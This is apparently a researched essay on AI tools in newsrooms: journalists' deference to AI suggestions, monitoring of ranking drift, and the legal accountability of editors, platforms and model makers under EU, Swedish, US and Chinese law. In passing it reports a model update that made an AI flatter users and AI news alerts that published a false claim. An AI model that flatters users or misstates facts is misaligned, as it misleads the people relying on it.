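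Some tools let the newsroom set the style of its headlines. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (Aperstein, Halifa and colleagues, 2026) uses two guide models to steer the wording as the main model writes. Adjusting the guides' weights moves the headline from a neutral paraphrase towards a more enticing one. As with X's reaction weights, choosing the setting is an editorial decision, and a newsroom should record who made it and when. A language model generated the clickbait examples used to train the guides, so the limit on clickbait partly reflects what that model produced as clickbait.

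A model's own estimate of its effect on readers is not very reliable. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) found that AI rewrites of partisan headlines made Americans more receptive to news from the other side, but that the models overestimated the effect. The original headlines were strongly biased, so rewriting milder ones may have less effect. The study also warns that readers might notice a mismatch between a neutral headline and a slanted article, and advises against discussing newsroom use until there is broader evidence.

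### Do journalists follow the suggestions?

In Whitney and Becker's study, wire editors tended to choose stories in the same mix as the cards they were given, so a model that preselects stories could influence editors who never consciously defer to it. The evidence on suggestions that journalists can see and reject is mixed, and much of it comes from small groups.

Whether people correct an AI seems to depend a good deal on how much effort it takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment where 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a favorable view of AI. These people weren't journalists, but a reporter on deadline faces the same temptation to avoid extra work. Reporters at Law360 mostly rejected suggested edits, which only meant leaving the sentence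 alone, but when a model has written the whole draft, accepting it is easier than changing it.

In *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025), two American television journalists made six short news videos, using an AI tool for the framing and script of each. They edited about half of the scripts. The study traced four of the six major problems in the finished videos, including unnecessary dialogue and too few facts, to the AI, so some of the tool's weaknesses remained in the videos despite the journalists' experience.

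Reporters' reliance on AI can also grow quickly. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) followed ten veteran reporters and ran their articles through detection software. The share written at least partly by AI rose from zero before ChatGPT to 40% in 2025, and to 90% for the most prolific of them. None of the ten told readers they had used AI. The researchers chose reporters who had already published several such articles, so the figures show how much reporters can come to use AI rather than how common its use is. The figures also don't show whether the reporters used AI to choose what their stories were about.

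Other reporters, interviewed in the Netherlands for *On Controlled Change* (2025), said that ChatGPT's story ideas were quick but generic and that they still relied on their own judgment. Interviews are weak evidence that journalists don't defer to a tool, since people seldom notice their own deference. In *NewsHomepages* (2025), models trained on different outlets' homepages ranked San Francisco policy documents as possible stories, and 81% of the journalists who saw the results would consider using such a system. That shows interest in the tool, but the study did not test whether journalists would defer to its rankings and overlook a good document near the bottom.

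### Logs, blind comparisons, contracts and the off switch

A log of suggestions should record the draft, the suggestion, the reason given, the model version and what the journalist did. Law360 comes closest to a documented example, but management said only that it could monitor whether employees used the tool. The newsroom could make better use of the same data by checking the tool itself. If reporters reject 90% of the flags on quotations, the developers should fix the tool, and managers have no reason to discipline the reporters. The log also has to include first drafts, since reporters may change those to avoid flags.

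Mel and Noir's study is a documented blind comparison, because the editors and the models rated the articles separately. But it was done only once, and detecting drift requires repeating it. A newsroom could have an editor and the tool each choose five stories from the same pool on 20 days a month. If they normally agree on 80 of the 100 choices, chance alone would typically make two months differ by about 6 points. A fall to 60 would be worth investigating, and the newsroom could use the panels and running sums from the Dutch research to do so.

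Unions can give journalists a say before a tool arrives. In the United States, 43 newsroom agreements contain AI clauses, according to AI CERTs, a certification company with an interest in the subject. By its account, management at Politico hoped to treat its AI tools as products outside the editorial rules, but arbitration confirmed that the union contract, which covers 270 journalists, applied to the tools. Politico now has to give 60 days' notice. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that a union at the video game company ZeniMax won a requirement that management negotiate before deploying new AI tools.

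Drift can begin when a supplier updates an existing tool, so requiring notice of new tools is less useful against it. A clause designed to address drift would also cover model changes and give the union access to the log.

The technology site CNET began publishing AI-written articles in late 2022 or earlier, and suspended them after news reports revealed that AI had written them, according to *Generate Articles, Publish Errors*. CNET could have switched off the tool sooner. OnLabor (2023) reports that an internal audit led to corrections on more than half of the articles. About 100 employees then sought to join a union, partly to have a say over AI.

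Stopping an AI tool also requires people who can do its work. One interviewee in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), a study of news recommendation engineers, said their organization had built its own version of ChatGPT and fired some proofreaders as a result. Microsoft could disable MSN's polls in a day because the site worked just as well without them. But turning off automated story selection would have required editors, and Microsoft had laid off many of the ones who could do the job.

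## Who is answerable: editors, platforms and model makers in law

A newspaper whose software cuts court reporting from 12% of the front page to 7% has probably broken no law. Every remaining story may be accurate, and readers have no legal right to the missing ones. In publishing cases, courts usually judge single items, such as a libel or a fraudulent advertisement, and value drift may not produce any unlawful item. Lawmakers also have good reason not to regulate editorial priorities, because a government with the power to punish editors for their choice of stories could use it against those who report too much about the government.

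Some laws cover patterns of editorial choices as well as individual items. They differ in whom they hold responsible, what that party has to prove, and who is allowed to check.

### One named editor in Sweden

Under Sweden's constitutional laws on free expression, a newspaper or its website must have a responsible editor, who alone bears criminal liability for what it publishes. The reporter normally bears none. The Swedish media authority, Mediemyndigheten, uses this responsibility in *Medieutblick 2025* to distinguish editorial media, which have an editor who answers for the content, from platforms for users' posts, which provide infrastructure.

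Other organizations can get the same protection for their websites by applying for a certificate. According to a guide from SKK, the Swedish Kennel Club, a certified site has to display the editor's name, and its owner has to keep a record of the content for six months.

The editor must have the power to stop anything from appearing, and courts assume that the editor knew about and approved everything that did appear. An editor therefore couldn't escape liability for a libel because software had put it at the top of the page. The law doesn't appear to settle how far this responsibility extends to an automated front page as a whole. But the editor can be convicted only of offenses on a fixed list, which includes defamation but not neglecting court coverage. The editor answers to the owner, the readers and the profession for a change in priorities.

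The Swedish rule still helps with drift because it identifies someone with the authority to accept or reject a change. At MSN, by contrast, Microsoft would not disclose whether any human editors remained.

The six-month record is less useful. If a newspaper suspects in late September that its page has changed since March, it may already have deleted the March material. The duty also concerns content, so a site could save every article without recording which ones each reader saw or in what order.

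Sveriges Radio requires its responsible publisher to approve AI material. This is practical for a news clip, but not for each answer that the broadcaster's AI search composes on request. The publisher can only approve the system in advance, based on tests, and would need to repeat the tests after each update for that approval to mean much.

### What large platforms owe under the Digital Services Act

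The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to online platforms of all sizes, but its strictest rules cover services that about 10% of the EU's population uses each month (Peers, 2026). Its definition of a recommender system, quoted in full in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023), includes even software that sets only the "relative order or prominence" of information. A newspaper that ranks its own articles is outside these rules because it isn't hosting other people's posts.

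| DSA article | What the largest services have to do | How it could help detect drift |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | State the main ranking parameters in their terms (platforms only) | Dated copies show which criteria changed |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks every year and reduce them | The assessment may measure changes in the feed |
| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | An outsider can examine the platform's evidence |
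| 38 | Offer a feed that isn't based on profiling | Researchers get a second feed for comparison |
| 40 | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Researchers could see the candidate pool and what users saw |

Article 27 is the weakest of these for detecting drift. Its text, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires a platform to disclose the "most significant" criteria. The law firm Freshfields points out that the platform needn't list every parameter. Retraining can also change the feed without making the terms inaccurate, as long as the criteria stay the same.

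German state law goes further by requiring platforms that carry news to publish their ranking criteria and promptly announce changes to them. Meta is contesting the law's application to Facebook. In December 2025 a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected Meta's appeal in summary proceedings, finding substantial evidence of a violation, according to *Meta must make Facebook more transparent for the time being* by Raue, which represents the regulator. The court left Meta's argument that the German rules conflict with EU law to be decided in the main proceedings.

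The risk assessment comes closest to covering a slow change in priorities. According to legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, services have to consider how the design of their recommender systems affects the risks they assess. These include harm to media pluralism and civic discourse, so a feed that gradually stopped showing local news could qualify even if every remaining post was lawful. But services have to look for harm, and a change in priorities isn't necessarily harmful. They also have to assess new features before launch if the features are likely to have a critical impact on the risks, but a company could plausibly argue that retraining an existing model every night doesn't create a new feature.

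The result of the yearly audit depends heavily on what the auditor measures. In the audit reports that platforms have published since late 2024, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company met its obligations. A platform might earn a favorable opinion for a well-documented risk assessment while its feed shows less and less news. Before the audits began, Meßmer and Degeling warned of "audit-washing," in which platforms use audits to legitimize what they already do.

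Under one proposal, auditors would start from a concrete scenario, such as a young adult in a crisis who gets too many videos about self-harm. They would choose measurements for that scenario and write a report detailed enough for others to repeat the work. For news, the scenario could be a resident of a small town whose feed stops showing reports about the council. If auditors repeated the same test every year, their reports would form a baseline. An auditor who picks a new scenario each year may find more kinds of harm but can't show whether any of them is growing.

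Outside researchers may do better with Article 40. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that approved researchers can request internal data to study systemic risks or a platform's remedies. Other researchers, including those at nonprofits, have a right to data that is already publicly accessible. The research group AlgorithmWatch is using the first route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites. A researcher studying drift would have to name a risk in the request, because a change in the feed is not itself one of the categories.

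### Enforcement so far

The European Commission, which supervises the largest services, had fined three companies under the DSA by November 6, 2026: X (€120 million), Temu (€200 million) and AliExpress (€550 million). None of the fines was for favoring some kinds of news over others. X was fined over its blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct these violations. It called this an important step in the right direction, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026).

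The Temu decision is more relevant to ranking, although Temu sells goods. Sarah K (2026) explains in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, that the company based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping and didn't examine whether its own recommender promoted illegal products. By the same reasoning, a social network would have to measure its own feed's effect on media pluralism rather than rely on studies of other networks.

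The European Commission's case against TikTok comes closest to the problem of drift. On November 6 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the "rabbit hole" effect of its For You feed. The more a user interacts with videos about sadness or body image, the more videos like them the feed recommends, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*. The harm comes from accumulation, so it can occur even if every video follows TikTok's rules.

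Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that the evidence in TikTok's 2025 risk report didn't fit this harm. TikTok's main remedy is software that spreads out videos on themes that could become a problem if someone watches many in a row. In the report, TikTok doesn't state how much repetition it tolerates, and it rates the remaining risk as "Medium" based partly on how many rule-breaking videos it removed. If the number of videos about loneliness in a user's daily feed of 200 rose from 10 to 40, and all of them were allowed, TikTok would remove none, so the number of removals wouldn't reflect the increase. Similarly, a newspaper can't show that its front page is balanced by counting its corrections.

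TikTok also gave one set of ratings to a broad category that includes long hours of use, repeated exposure and comparing oneself with others. If one of these risks grew and another shrank, the ratings could stay the same. The finding isn't final, and TikTok can still contest it. It concerns mental health, where regulators can point to vulnerable users. They would have a harder time showing who is harmed when a feed carries less political news.

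The Commission has also been investigating X's recommender systems since January 2026, including its switch to Grok-based ranking. The Commission's November list shows no decision in the case, which also covers sexualized images that users made with the Grok chatbot. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks what regulators can achieve against more contested harms if they can't enforce the rules on child sexual abuse material. Her worry seems justified for news ranking, since people who agree that such material is illegal may still disagree about how much political news a feed should contain.

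Users can sometimes enforce the DSA themselves. *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, describes a case the group won against Meta. A court ordered the company to let users switch easily between feeds and to remember their choice after they closed the app. An appeal court upheld the order and doubled the penalty for ignoring it. Meta has appealed again.

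Bits of Freedom then spent months checking whether Meta had complied. Two months after many users got the new interface, at least 4% of users still had the old one. Meta was also testing different versions on different groups, so the campaigners often couldn't tell whether they were seeing a test, a bug or a refusal to comply. If they had checked 20 randomly chosen accounts, they would have had a 44% chance of missing a version that 4% of users saw (0.96²⁰), and they would have needed 74 accounts for a 95% chance of finding it. An outsider checking whether a platform has corrected its ranking faces the same difficulty, and ranking is harder to see than a button. Bits of Freedom now believes Meta is complying.

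ChatGPT will come under the stricter rules in January 2027. The Commission designated it a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, because its search function had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT chooses and cites sources, because those choices affect how visible publishers are. It's less clear whether the assessment must cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. The designation doesn't subject ChatGPT to the duty to publish ranking parameters under Article 27, which covers platforms and not search engines.

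The EU's competition rules for dominant platforms don't fill these gaps. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) identifies fifteen objectives other than giving independent advice that can influence a platform's recommendations. The Digital Markets Act limits some of the resulting practices, such as a platform favoring its own products, but doesn't regulate the power to recommend as such.

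### When editorial control replaces a label

Two other EU laws deal more directly with publishers. The European Media Freedom Act, most of which has applied since August 2025, defines editorial responsibility as effective control over the selection and organization of content. A publisher that lets a supplier's model arrange its front page would have trouble showing effective control if it couldn't explain, test or change the result. It probably wouldn't need full knowledge of the model's parameters, just as it doesn't need full knowledge of a human editor's thinking. The Act doesn't require a newspaper to keep its mix of stories constant.

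The same law gives recognized media some protection from very large platforms. Before a platform restricts a news item for breaking its terms, it usually has to explain why and give the outlet 24 hours to reply. To qualify, outlets have to declare, among other things, that they don't provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. But this procedure wouldn't help against a general reduction in news like the one on Facebook between 2021 and 2024, because a platform that gives all news a lower score hasn't accused any item of breaking its terms, so no outlet gets a notice.

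Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. Anyone who publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or altered it. This duty doesn't apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can publish a reviewed AI summary without a label because readers have someone to hold responsible.

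That trade is reasonable for factual errors but works less well for omissions, because an editor who approves 60 summaries in an hour has no time to compare each one with the original. If the model gradually stopped including the defense's case in trial reports, every summary could pass review and none would carry a label. The disclosure duty also concerns text, so it doesn't cover software that only selects and orders articles written by people.

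### Ranking as speech in the United States

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion nevertheless likened platforms that compile a feed by their own standards to newspaper editors, whose choices the First Amendment protects. The Court left open whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to users' behavior.

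Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the opinion but wrote separately about automation. If people decide to exclude a message and an algorithm carries out their decision, the choice is still theirs. But a platform's owners might "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove hateful content. Barrett left open whether any human has made an expressive choice if a language model then decides what is hateful.

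X's engineers made a choice when they wrote a rule that favored paying accounts, but when a trained model learns to promote angry posts, it's harder to identify whose opinion the new ranking expresses. A platform therefore has its weakest claim to editorial freedom when its ranking has drifted. It could strengthen that claim by showing that managers had reviewed and approved the change, but it would then have to admit that the change was company policy.

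A platform that admits its feed is its own expression can lose legal protection for what the feed recommends. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok's For You feed recommended a video of the "blackout challenge," in which people choke themselves until they faint. TikTok relied on Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned from *Moody* that if a feed is the platform's own expression, its recommendations are the platform's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect. The court let the case continue without deciding whether TikTok was to blame.

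Other courts disagreed in 2025. In *M.P. v. Meta*, a different federal appeals court treated the ranking of other people's posts as part of publishing them, which Section 230 protects. A divided New York appeals court reached a similar result in *Patterson v. Meta*, a case about a racist mass shooting. The majority added that the First Amendment would protect the recommendations instead if they were Meta's own speech, and acknowledged that the companies would therefore win either way.

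On that view, a platform can be both a speaker and a conduit. The better argument for it is that newspapers also express themselves and carry other people's words. But a newspaper is liable for a libelous letter it chooses to print, and Section 230 spares platforms that liability. A company that wants protection from both the First Amendment and Section 230 should at least have to explain why its choices are enough like an editor's for the First Amendment but not for libel law.

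Generative models raise Barrett's question more sharply because they write the text as well as select it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge wasn't prepared, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Bassini's *Speech without a Speaker* considers protecting such output under people's right to receive information, which wouldn't require a human speaker. That right would protect a reader's access to an AI news summary, but it wouldn't establish who is responsible for the summary.

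In September 2026 the Frankfurt Regional Court rejected Meta's claim to be a neutral host and ruled against the company over fake advertisements and profiles that used a financial educator's name and face. Rijo (2026), in *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad*, reports that Meta lost the DSA's exemption for hosting services because its ad auction and feed algorithms give it control over what users see. The court ordered Meta to disclose how many views each fake received and how much revenue it earned. The judgment isn't final.

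Neither *Anderson* nor the Frankfurt ruling would make a platform liable for a feed that carries less court reporting. Both concern harmful items, and a plaintiff gains little by showing that a platform is responsible for an item's prominence when the item is lawful. The DSA's risk assessment avoids this problem because it requires the platform to examine its ranking whether or not a court would call the ranking speech.

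### A baseline written by the state

Chinese rules in force since March 2022 require companies that run recommendation algorithms to promote "mainstream values" and "positive energy." The companies must display content that fits those values prominently on homepages, in lists of trending searches and in pop-up notices, and must regularly check their models, data and results. Services that can influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities.

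The company therefore answers to the Chinese state for the direction of the whole feed, even if every item is lawful. A regulator that noticed fewer approved stories on a homepage could demand a correction without proving that anyone had been harmed. Some of the duties resemble European ones, such as letting users turn off personalization. The important difference is that the Chinese state sets the baseline, so its regulators can fault a platform for giving official values too little room, whereas European regulators can fault one for ignoring risks to pluralism.

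The Chinese rules impose the clearest legal duty to prevent drift, and they show why a clear duty isn't always desirable. If a model began to show more reports of official corruption, the rules would give the company a reason to treat this as a fault and correct it. The logs and selection ratios that help a newspaper protect its court reporting would work just as well for reducing the number of corruption reports.

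### When the newsroom can't inspect the model

Publishers can also disagree with their suppliers about who is responsible. In *Towards a Normative Perspective on Journalistic AI*, Helberger, van Drunen and colleagues (2022) start from the view that the media are responsible for deciding how they use AI. They also ask whether the media can exercise that responsibility. This is doubtful if a newspaper rents a model that it can't inspect and whose maker can change it at any time.

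One argument for holding the publisher solely responsible is that it chose the tool, puts its name on the result and can stop using the tool. It can also run a probe set without access to the model's internals. Readers have no contract with the model maker and often don't know which company it is, so shared responsibility could leave them with two organizations blaming each other. On this view, a newspaper that can't tell whether a tool is drifting shouldn't use that tool to arrange its front page.

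Press councils, the profession's own complaints bodies, tend to support this position. Finnish journalists' guidelines forbid newsrooms to let anyone outside the editorial office decide content. In 2019 Finland's Council for Mass Media, which applies the guidelines, treated automation and personalization as journalistic choices, so a newsroom can't blame a software company for them. But press councils mostly consider complaints about particular pieces of journalism, so a reader can complain about an unfair trial report much more easily than about 45 trial reports that never reached the front page.

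Holding the publisher solely responsible makes less sense when it didn't choose the tool. Apple's AI news alerts falsely announced that Luigi Mangione, a murder suspect, had killed himself, and attributed the claim to the BBC, which had not reported this and had no control over the software. Apple later suspended the service, as the law firm Bird & Bird recounts.

Even when a newsroom chooses its own tool, there is a good case for sharing responsibility with the supplier. Only the supplier can see how it trained the model and decide when to update it. A newsroom couldn't have prevented the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users by reviewing its own work more carefully. If suppliers are liable for problems they could have prevented, they will have a reason to test updates and warn their customers.

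EU law makes model makers only partly answerable for value drift. Under the AI Act, makers of general-purpose models have to give companies that build on them technical documentation describing the model's capabilities and limits, but they don't have to predict how an update will affect a newspaper's choice of stories. A revised directive on product liability, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, makes manufacturers liable for defects, including some that they introduce through updates. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a newspaper couldn't use it to claim for readers' trust lost because its selection of front-page stories had drifted.

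Model makers' standard terms typically leave the customer to check the output, which puts most of the burden on the publisher. A newsroom with enough bargaining power could ask for more in its contract, including a fixed model version, 30 days' notice of any update, access to the old version long enough to run its probe set on both the old and new versions, and a refund if the supplier changes the model without notice. Guidelines that a Council of Europe committee adopted in 2023 include a checklist for news organizations buying AI systems. A local paper with a standard subscription probably can't negotiate any of these terms, though several papers buying together might.

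In some cases, nobody may be fairly to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that a machine that learns can behave in ways neither its maker nor its user can predict, and that we normally blame people only for what they can control. Suppose a supplier improves a model's summaries for millions of customers and, as a side effect, the model begins to rate court stories lower at one newspaper, so the town gets less news about its courts. The supplier has never heard of the newspaper, and the editor has no reason to expect this particular change, so both have acted reasonably.

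The argument is persuasive about the first few weeks but weaker after that, because an editor who can't foresee a particular change can still expect models to change, and can count court stories every month. A newspaper that never counts is partly responsible for its own ignorance. A supplier that withholds the date of an update has also helped create the gap.

An editor can also be answerable for something without being to blame for it. Sweden's responsible editor answers for articles she hasn't read because readers and courts need someone with the power to act. A publisher could answer for its front page on the same terms, even if its editor didn't cause the drift. The editor would have to explain the change, decide whether to keep it and, if the contract allows, recover the cost from the supplier.
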